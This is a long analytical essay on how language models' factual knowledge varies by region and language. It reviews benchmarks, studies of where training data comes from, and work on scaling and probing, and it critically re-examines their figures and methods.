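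The grouping of regions is a more serious problem. Truong and colleagues counted Oceania in the Global South and Southeast Asia in the Global North. As a result, more than half of the 107 "Global South" journeys were in Sydney and Melbourne. About 60% of the 404 "Global North" journeys were in Kuala Lumpur and Istanbul, although the World Bank then classed Malaysia and Turkey as upper-middle-income. All seven models did better on Southeast Asia than on Oceania, so the less wealthy region did better in the comparison with the most data.

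Differences in the type of journey account for some of this. All the Sydney journeys were hikes, while most of those in Kuala Lumpur were by bus or car, and models did better at following roads than footpaths. But this cannot explain the low scores in Iran, where 26 of the 30 journeys were by car. Those scores are the strongest evidence here of a disadvantage for a poorer country, though they come from a single area, where the roads may be poorly mapped or unusually hard to follow. The test as a whole doesn't settle whether models do worse in poorer places.

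### Little-known places in rich countries

National averages can also hide large differences within a country. Models do well on national statistics for the United States, but *LocalBench* found that they know little about many of its counties. The benchmark has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states, drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. Models with web search got the top scores, 56.8% on non-numerical questions and 15.5% on numerical ones. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 52.5% and 12.8%.

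This is partly because the questions are hard. One asks what percentage of a county's cropland was fertilised in 2022, and another asks for the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the official figure. Few people living in the county could have answered either question.

Refusals also had some effect on the scores. GPT-4o answered only 40% of the numerical questions and GPT-4.1 answered all of them, yet both had an accuracy of 6.2%. If declined questions counted as wrong, GPT-4o was right on about 16% of the questions it answered. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered every numerical question, so refusals cannot explain its low score.

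These results show that models can do badly on obscure places even in one of the richest countries. The benchmark covers only the United States, so models might do even worse on obscure places elsewhere, such as the districts of Chad. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions about, for example, American counties and Nigerian local government areas of similar size.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models sometimes answered more questions correctly about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain. Japan is rich, so its results count mainly against a simple Western advantage rather than an income gap. India is much poorer than Germany or Spain, so its results are an exception to both patterns. The models generally did better in Western languages, but this did not give Western countries higher scores.

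## Whether models lack local knowledge or local language

A wrong answer about Ghana can have several causes. Suppose someone asks a model in Twi, one of Ghana's main languages, how much notice an employer must give before dismissing a worker. The model may not have learned the Ghanaian rule. It may have learned the rule but misinterpret the Twi. Or it may interpret the Twi correctly but answer for another country.

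Each problem has a different remedy. A model that lacks the rule needs more training text about Ghana or access to a search engine. A model that processes Twi poorly needs more training in Twi, and until then the user may get a better answer by asking in English. If the model answered for the wrong country, the user only has to name the right one. The distinction also affects how to interpret a newer model's higher score, because a model that has improved at Twi will answer more Twi questions about Ghana correctly even if it has gained no new knowledge of the country.

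### Exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark of exam questions, offers a way to separate knowledge from language. Its researchers collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. The questions come from academic, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries, up from 52 in the first version, *INCLUDE* (2024). Native speakers checked the questions for extraction errors. GPT-5.5 then translated them all into English, so that models could answer each one in its original language and in English.

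GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four kinds, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The same everywhere | What is the square root of 144? |
| Region-conditional | Depends on a country's rules or institutions | What is the speed limit in towns? |
| Region-anchored | A fixed, widely documented fact about a place | What is the capital of Ghana? |
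| Region-embedded | A fixed fact found mainly in local sources | Which drum leads a certain village dance? |

A question about local rules counts as region-conditional even if it names the country. The last two kinds differ in whether English-language or other widely available reference works would normally contain the fact.

### Well-documented facts and local facts

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models read the questions in the original language, with each language counting equally.

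| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B (open-weight) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |

Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The average drop was 14.5 percentage points for the four frontier models and 14.4 points for the open-weight models.

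Average accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in both groups between well-documented and local facts, from about 84% to 69% for the frontier models and from about 52% to 38% for the open-weight models, but the frontier models were still better at local facts. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25 × (1 − k). On that assumption, the share of answers known fell from 78% to 59% for the frontier models, a drop of about a quarter, and from 37% to 17% for the open-weight models, a drop of more than half. Some of the weakest models were so close to chance on well-documented facts that their accuracy had little room to fall.

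Among models that started from a similar level, stronger ones also lost less accuracy. Gemma 4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well on region-anchored questions, but Gemma's accuracy then fell by 23 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 17. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 11 points, although its error rate nearly doubled, from 13.6% to 24.8%.

This comparison is between kinds of knowledge, not between rich and poor countries. For example, a question about an obscure Japanese custom is region-embedded, while one about Ghana's capital is region-anchored. The researchers warn against comparing countries or languages by these scores, because each country's questions come from different exams that vary in subject and difficulty.

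The sorting is also imprecise. To check GPT-5.5's labels, two human experts in AI independently sorted 100 of the questions and agreed on 76, a kappa of 0.676 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.5's average kappa with the two experts was slightly higher, at 0.727. But the experts worked from English translations and had to judge how well reference works cover facts from dozens of countries. Random labelling errors would mix the two kinds of question and make the measured fall too small. If GPT-5.5 tended to label facts it did not know as local, the measured fall would be too large, at least for GPT-5.5 itself.

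### The same question in two languages

Asking each question in English and in the original language produces four possible outcomes.

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the original language** | The model probably knows the fact | The fact may be easier to recall in the local language, or the translation may be bad |
| **Wrong in the original language** | The model may read the local language badly | The model may not know the fact |

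On questions that depend on the region, the four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 13.6% of these questions correctly only in the original language and 3.8% only in English. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 13.0% and 24.0%.

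Luck accounts for many of these one-sided results, especially with weak models. A model that guessed in both languages would be right in exactly one of them on 37.5% of questions, split evenly between the two. The difference between the two shares is therefore more informative than the size of either.

A bad translation could also give the original language an advantage. A question about spelling or grammar may make no sense in English, and language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions. The region-agnostic questions provide a partial check, since they require no local knowledge. Even on these, Gemini 3.5 Flash did 5.6 points better in the original language and GPT-5.5 did 2.7 points better, so translation probably lowers scores somewhat. On region-embedded questions, their advantages were 11.9 and 9.1 points. The original-language advantage was therefore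 about 6 points larger on region-embedded questions for both models, and it was 5 points larger for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8 points larger for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of this difference may arise because models recall local facts more easily in the local language, and the rest because local terms are harder to translate than mathematics.

A similar subtraction suggests that language is the main reason open-weight models fail in other languages on questions they can answer in English. Llama 3.1 8B missed the original-language version of 57.5% of the region-dependent questions it answered correctly in English, and 54.2% of the region-agnostic ones. The two rates differed by at most 5.8 points for any model, so most of the loss occurs even when questions require no regional knowledge.

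Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used the same kind of subtraction on about 80 models and 13 languages. They measured the difference between each model's performance in the local language and in English on questions about local culture, then subtracted the same difference on general questions to remove the effect of weak language skills. On their scale of ability, the average difference for Telugu and Nepali was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.95, which suggests that models could recall local culture more easily in these languages than in English, but that their weak language skills hid this advantage in their scores. The result was positive for 98% of model-language pairs.

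Part of that effect may come from translation. The general questions were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on cultural ones, and both make the effect look larger. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which limits the problem. *INCLUDE-2.0* largely avoids it because both kinds of question were originally written in the local language.

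Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that language training helps. Five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better on cultural questions in their added language than in English. General-purpose models did about equally well in both or better in English.

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Afri-MCQA* that language was the main limitation for African languages. They asked questions about culturally relevant pictures in English and 15 African languages, including Twi. Switching from English to an African language lowered scores by 2 to 20 points on these questions and by 11 to 47 points on two tests of general language skill and knowledge. But this comparison does not measure missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, answered 79% of the cultural questions correctly in English and 76% in the African languages, so the share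 it got wrong even in English was much larger than the drop from switching language. Afolabi and colleagues found that missing knowledge clearly outweighed language for Nigerian statistics. They suggest that the results differ because the web covers everyday culture much better than official figures.

The pictures test also shows how much answer options help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own answers in English, its score fell to 38%. Removing lucky guesses alone would have lowered it only to about 72%, so the options must also have helped the model recall answers or rule some out, unless the grading of written answers was very strict. *INCLUDE-2.0* uses only multiple choice, so its scores probably overstate how well models would answer users who offer no options.

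### Questions that models fail in both languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* calls a question "knowledge-dark" if the models it tested, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either language. This was true of 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions.

| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
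| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares among countries with large samples. Qatar and Israel had higher shares, but their samples were only 259 and 117 questions, respectively.

A model could know a fact and still fail the question in both the original language and English, because GPT-5.5 produced the English version and may have misread the original. Ghana's questions are in six languages and Nigeria's in 13, many of them with few speakers and little text online. The best model answered only 46% of the questions in Ghana's Ga and Dangme correctly. In Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia, no model scored above 27%.

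Models also did significantly worse than chance on about half of the knowledge-dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so models must have tended to choose the same wrong options, perhaps because they shared a misconception or because the answer key or the translation was wrong.

The measure also reflects the weaker models more than the strongest. It pools 23 models, most of them open-weight, so a question that all four frontier models got right could still count as knowledge-dark if nearly all the others got it wrong. The shares for Ghana and Nigeria are consistent with a real lack of knowledge, but they do not show how much knowledge the best models lack.

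### Whether larger models close the language gap

To find out whether size helps, the researchers fitted a regression to the results of open-weight models on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should not matter. The companies behind the frontier models do not publish their sizes, so the analysis leaves those models out. In simplified form, the equation is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × log(size) + c × L + d × L × log(size)

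where L is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The researchers also allowed for differences between model families, languages and individual questions. A negative c means that an average-sized model does worse in the original language, and a positive d means that this disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

Larger models were more accurate (b = 0.43), and models did worse in the original language than in English (c = −0.37). The 95% intervals for both estimates exclude zero. The estimate for d was 0.08, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.45, so the gap could be shrinking, growing or staying the same.

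This range is wide in practice. For a typical question, the estimates imply that an average-sized model is right 54% of the time in English and 45% in the original language. With natural logarithms, a model ten times as large would be right about 76% of the time in English and 72% in the original language. But the interval for d alone allows anything from 57% to 86% in the original language, or from 19 points below English to 10 points above it.

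The scores of individual models suggest more narrowing than the regression does.

| Family | English advantage, smallest model listed | English advantage, largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.2 points (4B) | 4.0 points (27B) |
| Qwen 3 | 9.6 points (8B) | 7.3 points (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.3 points (8B) | 10.1 points (70B) |
| Aya Expanse | 16.5 points (8B) | 13.0 points (32B) |
| Apertus | 9.2 points (8B) | 9.2 points (70B) |

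The gap narrowed in four of the five families and stayed the same in the other. The regression also included models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. A model that guesses in both languages has no gap, so the gap may grow with size before shrinking, which this equation cannot represent. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* also found that larger models were more accurate overall, although several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

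Three of the four frontier models did better in the original language even on region-agnostic questions. Weak language skills therefore no longer seem to be the usual obstacle for the strongest models when all 91 languages are weighted equally, though they may still hurt performance in languages such as Ga and Oromo. Better multilingual training data and larger models may both have contributed to this improvement.

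### Facts that models know but do not always recall

A model can also know a fact, understand the question and still answer incorrectly in one language. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, which has an article only in Hindi Wikipedia. When asked what year Kreeda Bharti began, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right answer, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. Its answers in other languages varied widely but were centred near 1992, which should not happen if the model could not connect questions in those languages to what it had learned in Hindi.

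Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Results in different languages agreed more closely as they combined more answers. They estimate that for 90 to 95% of questions, the difference between languages came from less consistent answers rather than a different underlying answer. Combining several answers, such as by taking the most common one, could therefore recover some facts without new training. Their methods raised scores for transferring knowledge between languages by up to 12 points. Combining answers cannot recover facts that a model has not learned in any language.

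Writing systems are a further obstacle. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open-weight models on facts likely to appear in only one or a few languages. After adjusting for how well each model read the language of the question, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the source of the fact used the same script. Sharing a language or language family made no significant further difference. Giving three of the models the relevant names in the original script raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions in a different script and by 0.5 points on same-script questions, so unfamiliar spellings of names explain only a small part of the gap.

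Script is unlikely to explain the results for Ghana and Nigeria, because the main languages of both countries normally use the Latin alphabet, as English does.

### Answers that use another country's rules

*INCLUDE-2.0* cannot show how often models assume the wrong country, because its prompt always includes the right one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about laws and public services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without specifying a country. When told to give only one answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

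The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. Under the same instruction, Chinese-made models used American rules in 81% of their English replies, compared with 70% for American-made ones. Without added instructions, the American-made models used American rules in 29% of their English replies. They usually compared several countries or explained the general principle instead.

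Such errors can be hard to notice because the answer may be correct for the country the model assumed. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for questions from people seeking information, has a checklist of warning signs, such as citing the US tax agency as the main authority, or presenting $250,000 as the normal limit on insured savings, when the user has not mentioned the United States.

English is the official language of Ghana, so a Ghanaian who asks about employment law in English and does not name the country could easily get American rules. Wang and Suresh did not test Twi or any other African language, so it is unclear which country's rules a model would use if asked in one of those languages. They recommend that chatbots ask where the user is, or start by saying which country the answer covers.

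## Under-representation in training data, and whether larger models overcome it

The usual explanation for regional gaps in factual recall is that people write less about some places than about others. Models learn a fact less reliably when few documents contain it, so they should recall facts about those places less accurately. For instance, Ohio's unemployment rate might appear in thousands of news stories, and Chad's in a handful of reports.

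If under-representation in training data causes the regional gaps, developers could narrow them by adding text about neglected places, or perhaps by building models large enough to learn from a few mentions. There is good evidence that training text is uneven and that models are less accurate on rare facts. The evidence that this causes the regional gaps is weaker because it is mostly correlational, and countries with little text also tend to differ from others in wealth, language and the quality of their statistics.

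### Where training text comes from

Many developers have trained models on C4, a large collection of English web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traced a sample of 175,000 C4 pages to the countries that hosted them and found that 51.3% were on American servers. For every 10,000 American pages, the sample had about 340 hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that American servers held most of the pages in five training collections, and that servers in other English-speaking countries held most of the rest.

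Server location is only a rough guide to a website's origin, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. *AboutMe* (2024) instead located websites using the pages where their owners describe themselves. Most of the English-language sites it could locate were still American or British, but India came third and South Africa was in the top ten.

Another common figure is that South America, or Africa and South America, supply less than 0.2% of training data. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), for example, describe it in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* as the share of data that originates in South America. The figure comes from *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which audited 3,916 public datasets and recorded where the organisations that made them are headquartered. African and South American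 organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of the text, and North American and European ones for 93%. The concentration of text datasets in a few countries had not changed significantly since 2013.

These percentages measure who makes datasets, not which places the text describes. If an American university builds a dataset from Wikipedia articles about Chad, the dataset counts as American. This distinction matters here because about half of the text came from encyclopaedias, mainly Wikipedia. The text part of the audit also covers only post-training data, which developers use to teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. It leaves out the far larger body of text from which models learn most of their facts.

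Datasets from language-technology research also cover countries unevenly. According to *AtlasNLP* (2026), 39 of 197 countries had no dataset that explicitly represented them, and 121 had ten or fewer. But more than four fifths of the datasets did not name a country, so actual coverage is probably somewhat better.

### Why rare facts are harder to learn

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

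The estimate is so large because accuracy on rare facts rises slowly with size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding that in BLOOM, a family of open-weight models from 2022, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about the same number of percentage points. If each increase added 10 points, going from 15% to 55% would take four of them, or a model 10,000 times as large.

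Limited storage may be part of the reason. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would hold less than 2 gigabytes. It also describes "knowledge overshadowing", in which a well-known fact suppresses the recall of a related but rarer one. This could be one reason models give American answers instead of local ones, even when they have learned both.

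### Countries that models rarely mention

To test whether a model's output reflects the geography of its training text, researchers need to count the places mentioned in that text. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues did this for the Pile, a public training collection. They also gave ten models the beginning of a sentence, such as "I live in", and calculated the probability each model assigned to each of 127 countries coming next. They repeated this with 955 wordings and compared the results with each country's share of the world's English speakers.

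A country experiences "erasure" if its share of English speakers is more than three times the probability that the model gives it. The overall score is

erasure = sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over the erased countries

where p is a country's share of English speakers and q is the model's probability. A country with 6% of the speakers and a probability of 1% adds 0.06 × log 6, or about 0.11. A country with 0.06% and 0.01% has the same ratio but adds only 0.001, because fewer people live there. One with 2% and 1% adds nothing, because the ratio is below three.

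The ten models were versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and OpenLLaMA, with 117 million to 20 billion parameters. Erasure affected Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda in all ten, and another 17 countries in at least one. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Model size made little difference to erasure.

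GPT-NeoX had an erasure score of 0.46 when Schwöbel and colleagues compared its country mentions with each country's share of English speakers. The score fell to 0.08 when they compared them with country mentions in the Pile, its training data, so the model mentioned countries in about the same proportions as the text it was trained on. The Pile itself also scored 0.46 against the English-speaking population. Models are trained to predict text as it is, so the data are a plausible cause of the imbalance, and it makes sense that a larger model would not correct it. But Schwöbel and colleagues say that they found a strong correlation and did not establish the cause experimentally.

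They also reduced erasure in the smallest GPT-2 by training it further to match countries' shares of English speakers. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5%. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The extra training made the model more likely to mention Uganda but gave it no text about Uganda to learn from. Erasure is a form of omission, so reducing it does not necessarily make answers about a country more accurate.

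### Place names in fragments

Companies rarely publish their training text, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of what it contains. One is the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of words and fragments called tokens. In many models, common words have their own tokens, while rarer words are split into several. In the models that Schwöbel and colleagues tested, "Uganda" becomes "U", "g" and "anda". If a city's name has its own token, it was probably common in the text that developers used to build the vocabulary.

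Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, used four indicators to measure geographic bias in ten models. One was how many of the world's 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people were in each model's vocabulary. BERT, a small model from 2018, has tokens for London and Paris but not for Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The second indicator was whether a model could name the country a city is in. The table gives both as percentages.

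| | North America | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in BERT's vocabulary | 34 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Right country, BERT | 21 | 37 | 53 | 19 |
| Right country, Llama 2 (7B) | 72 | 71 | 79 | 69 |
| Right country, Llama 3 (8B) | 78 | 71 | 81 | 71 |
| Right country, Mistral 7B v0.3 | 74 | 61 | 75 | 66 |
| Right country, GPT-3.5 | 75 | 71 | 84 | 81 |

Decoupes and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are less accurate about countries with little coverage in the training data. The results for Africa fit this conclusion, but the continental averages as a whole do not. BERT did best on Asia, where few cities have their own token, and poorly on North America, where many do. Shared city names explain some of this, since models often placed American cities called Paris, Rome or Athens in Europe. Asia may have been easier because many of its large cities are in China and India,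 so guessing one of those two countries is often correct.

The vocabulary indicator works only for some older models, where a split name is a sign of thin coverage. Llama 3's vocabulary contains 2.2% of the African cities and 1.4% of the North American ones. Many of the few cities in newer models' vocabularies are there because their names are also ordinary words, such as Bath. Decoupes and colleagues themselves say that the indicator is not useful for large language models.

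When models had to name the country of a large city, the paper's results show the African disadvantage disappearing even before 2024. Africa was 18 points behind Europe with BERT, 2 behind with Llama 2, level with Llama 3 and 10 ahead with GPT-3.5. The paper nevertheless calls Africa the continent that models understand least.

The third indicator compares the geographic distance between two cities with their "semantic distance", which is how far apart their names are in the model's internal representation. If a model has learned geography, nearby cities should usually have a small semantic distance. The relationship was weak everywhere. With Llama 3, geographic distance accounted for 8% of the variation in semantic distance among African cities, 8% in North America, 18% in Europe and 27% in Asia.

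The fourth indicator is meant to find places that a model treats as unusually remote. It divides semantic distance by geographic distance, after adding one to each:

distortion = (1 + semantic distance) ÷ (1 + geographic distance)

Europe had the highest average index and Oceania the lowest in every model, which Decoupes and colleagues interpret as Eastern Europe being isolated and Oceania being unnaturally close to the rest of the world. But Oceania's average was between 0.78 and 0.81 times Europe's in all eight models in their table, even though the models differ greatly in design and training data. The likely reason is that the index divides by geographic distance, and Oceania is far from most of the world's large cities while Europe is near many of them. Europe would therefore score higher even if a model treated all cities as equally far apart in meaning, which makes the index weak evidence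 about training data.

Thin coverage also did not clearly hurt performance on a practical task. Decoupes and colleagues looked at earlier results for BERT and similar models that sorted tweets about 19 disasters into categories such as damage and rescue. The models' second- and third-highest scores were for earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico, while their scores for several American hurricanes were near the lowest. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the country, although the American tweets also named streets and other local places more often, which may have made them harder to classify.

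### English speakers whom models predict unequally

Comparisons between countries are often also comparisons between languages, so Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) used only English in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*. They collected tweets from within 25 km of 927 airports in 130 countries and grouped them into about 86,000 samples. Every sample had one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "money" and "school", to keep the topics similar.

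They then measured how well models from the OPT and BLOOM families predicted each sample. The table shows perplexity in standard deviations from the average, and a negative score means the model predicted the tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT (2.7B) | BLOOM (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
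| France | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both models predicted American and British tweets best and South and Southeast Asian tweets worst. They predicted English tweets from Nigeria better than those from France. Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between a country's score and its population or GDP per person, or between a local area's score and how much international air travel it has.

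These results suggest that the training text may come disproportionately from some places, but neither model family's developers have published where its training text comes from. Another possible cause is that tweets from Manila or Kuala Lumpur mix in Tagalog or Malay words, which would raise perplexity however much local English the model had seen. Unfamiliar grammar and unfamiliar names both raise perplexity, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the model knows few facts about a place.

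The geographic pattern was nearly the same across sizes, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 among the three OPT models, so larger models had trouble with the same places as smaller ones. These results can't show whether the gap narrowed or widened overall, because Dunn and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to have the same spread.

### Wealth, population and English

The amount of text about a country seems to depend on its total GDP. Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a country's GDP and how often it appeared in image captions from one large collection. Appearances correlated less with land area (0.43), number of internet users (0.35), population (0.32) and GDP per person (0.27). A populous but poor country therefore gets far fewer captions than a rich country with a similar population. These captions train models that handle images, but the pattern fits the link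 between GDP and accuracy on news events in *TiEBe*.

A correlation between a country's GDP and model accuracy does not isolate the effect of training text, because countries with large economies may also have more reliable official statistics and be the subject of easier questions about widely reported events.

The effect of internet access is just as hard to isolate. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models predicted opinion more accurately in countries where more people were online and GDP per person was higher. Across the models, internet access explained only 8 to 24% of the variation in error, and GDP per person only 11 to 27%. The two factors overlap heavily because people in richer countries are more likely to be online, so these figures don't establish which matters more.

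Japan is rich and produces a great deal of text, but little of it is in English, so a count of English pages understates what a multilingual model could learn about Japan. But by the server counts, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines all had few pages in C4, so speaking English is probably not enough to give a country much text online.

### Removing a continent from the training text

The best way to separate these causes is to change only the training text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. They trained some models on news from one continent, some on news from three, and some on news from all four. Every model processed 41.9 billion tokens in total.

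Models trained on text from a single continent predicted new articles from that continent better than articles from elsewhere. Leaving any one continent out of the training data raised perplexity on its articles. The language, type of text, model design and amount of training were the same across models, so the missing regional text is by far the most likely cause of these differences.

This is the strongest evidence here for the training-data explanation, but it does not test factual accuracy directly. A model may find Kenyan news harder to predict because the names are unfamiliar, yet still answer questions about Kenya correctly. Removing a continent entirely is also more drastic than having too little text about it, so the experiment cannot show how much text a developer would need to add. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once.

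The experiment also tested whether labels could replace missing text. In some versions, each article began with its web address, country and continent. These labels generally improved predictions but did not make up for the missing continent's text.

Labels did help models choose between facts they had already learned. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote 1,700 questions, such as which agency publishes the census figures, each with different answers for two countries. They checked whether changing the country in the prompt shifted the model towards the right answer for both countries. Models with 1 billion parameters passed this test on 6.0% of the questions when trained without labels and 7.8% when trained with them. For models with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%.

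The larger models did much better with or without labels. Some of that improvement may have come from the prompt, since only the larger models were instructed not to answer for a different country.

Adding text in a language can also improve a model. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini further trained a small model, originally trained in English, on Portuguese web pages, which raised its scores on Portuguese tests. But this mainly shows that the model became better at Portuguese, not that it learned more about Brazil or Mozambique. A fuller test would add text about a few poorly covered countries, then compare the model's factual accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar countries that the new text didn't cover.

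### What happens as models grow

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examines the effect of model size using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, the Pile. It uses probing, which looks for information in a model's internal numbers instead of in its answers.

For each of 39,504 places, they gave the model the question "Where is X in the world?" and recorded its internal numbers at the end of the place name. They used 80% of the places to fit a linear formula that converted those numbers into latitude and longitude, and tested it on the rest. If the formula works for places outside the 80%, the model's representation must contain information about location.

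Error fell on every continent as the models grew, but Godey and colleagues saw no significant narrowing of the differences between continents. They also measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs of errors ÷ (number of errors × their sum)

If each pair is counted once, the Gini coefficient is 0 when all errors are equal and approaches 1 when one place accounts for all the error. It rose with model size, which the researchers interpret as larger models being more biased. But the coefficient is a relative measure, so it can rise even when absolute differences shrink. In the earlier invented example, it rises from 0.10 to 0.17 while the difference between rich and poor countries halves from 10 points to 5. The larger Pythia models performed better for every continent, but their remaining error was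 more concentrated.

Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries mentioned more often in the Pile, but the correlation was mild and was not significant for the smallest model. Errors were larger further south, although this pattern weakened as the models grew. A place's population made no difference. The method may account for some of the southern disadvantage. Godey and colleagues used a kind of formula that pulls estimates towards the middle of the data, which tends to increase the error for places near the edges of the map, such as those in Oceania.

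In *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe reversed the question for later models, giving them coordinates and asking for the country. They chose 20 random points in each of 177 countries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Africa | Asia | South America | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 9 | 28 | 27 | 30 | 56 |
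| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17 | 39 | 47 | 50 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 8 | 13 | 30 | 31 | 24 |

Llama 2 did nearly as badly on Europe as on Africa. Llama 3.1, which is only slightly larger, improved on both but far more on Europe, so the gap grew from 1 point to 50. Something other than size must explain most of that change, perhaps newer or more plentiful training data.

Surprisingly, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. It named the right continent for only 46% of the African points, compared with 79% for the smaller model. Stillman and Kruspe had compressed the larger model to save memory, which may partly explain the gap, so the comparison is poor evidence that size itself makes models worse at geography.

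These results seem to conflict with the finding that Africa's disadvantage in naming a city's country disappeared. One possible reason is that a gap in knowledge, like the gap between languages, can grow before it shrinks. As models get stronger, they learn common facts first, which opens a gap, and the gap closes only when they learn the rare facts too.

In an example with invented figures, a rare fact appears in one-hundredth as many documents as a common one, and a tenfold increase in either the number of documents or model size adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer.

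| Relative model size | Common fact | Rare fact | Difference | Ratio of errors, rare to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 points | 1.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 48 points | 2.0 |
| 100 | 88% | 12% | 76 points | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% | 48 points | 28 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 points | 48 |

The difference rises and then falls, while the ratio of errors rises throughout. Two tests of the same models could therefore give conflicting results only because one covers well-documented facts and the other covers obscure ones.

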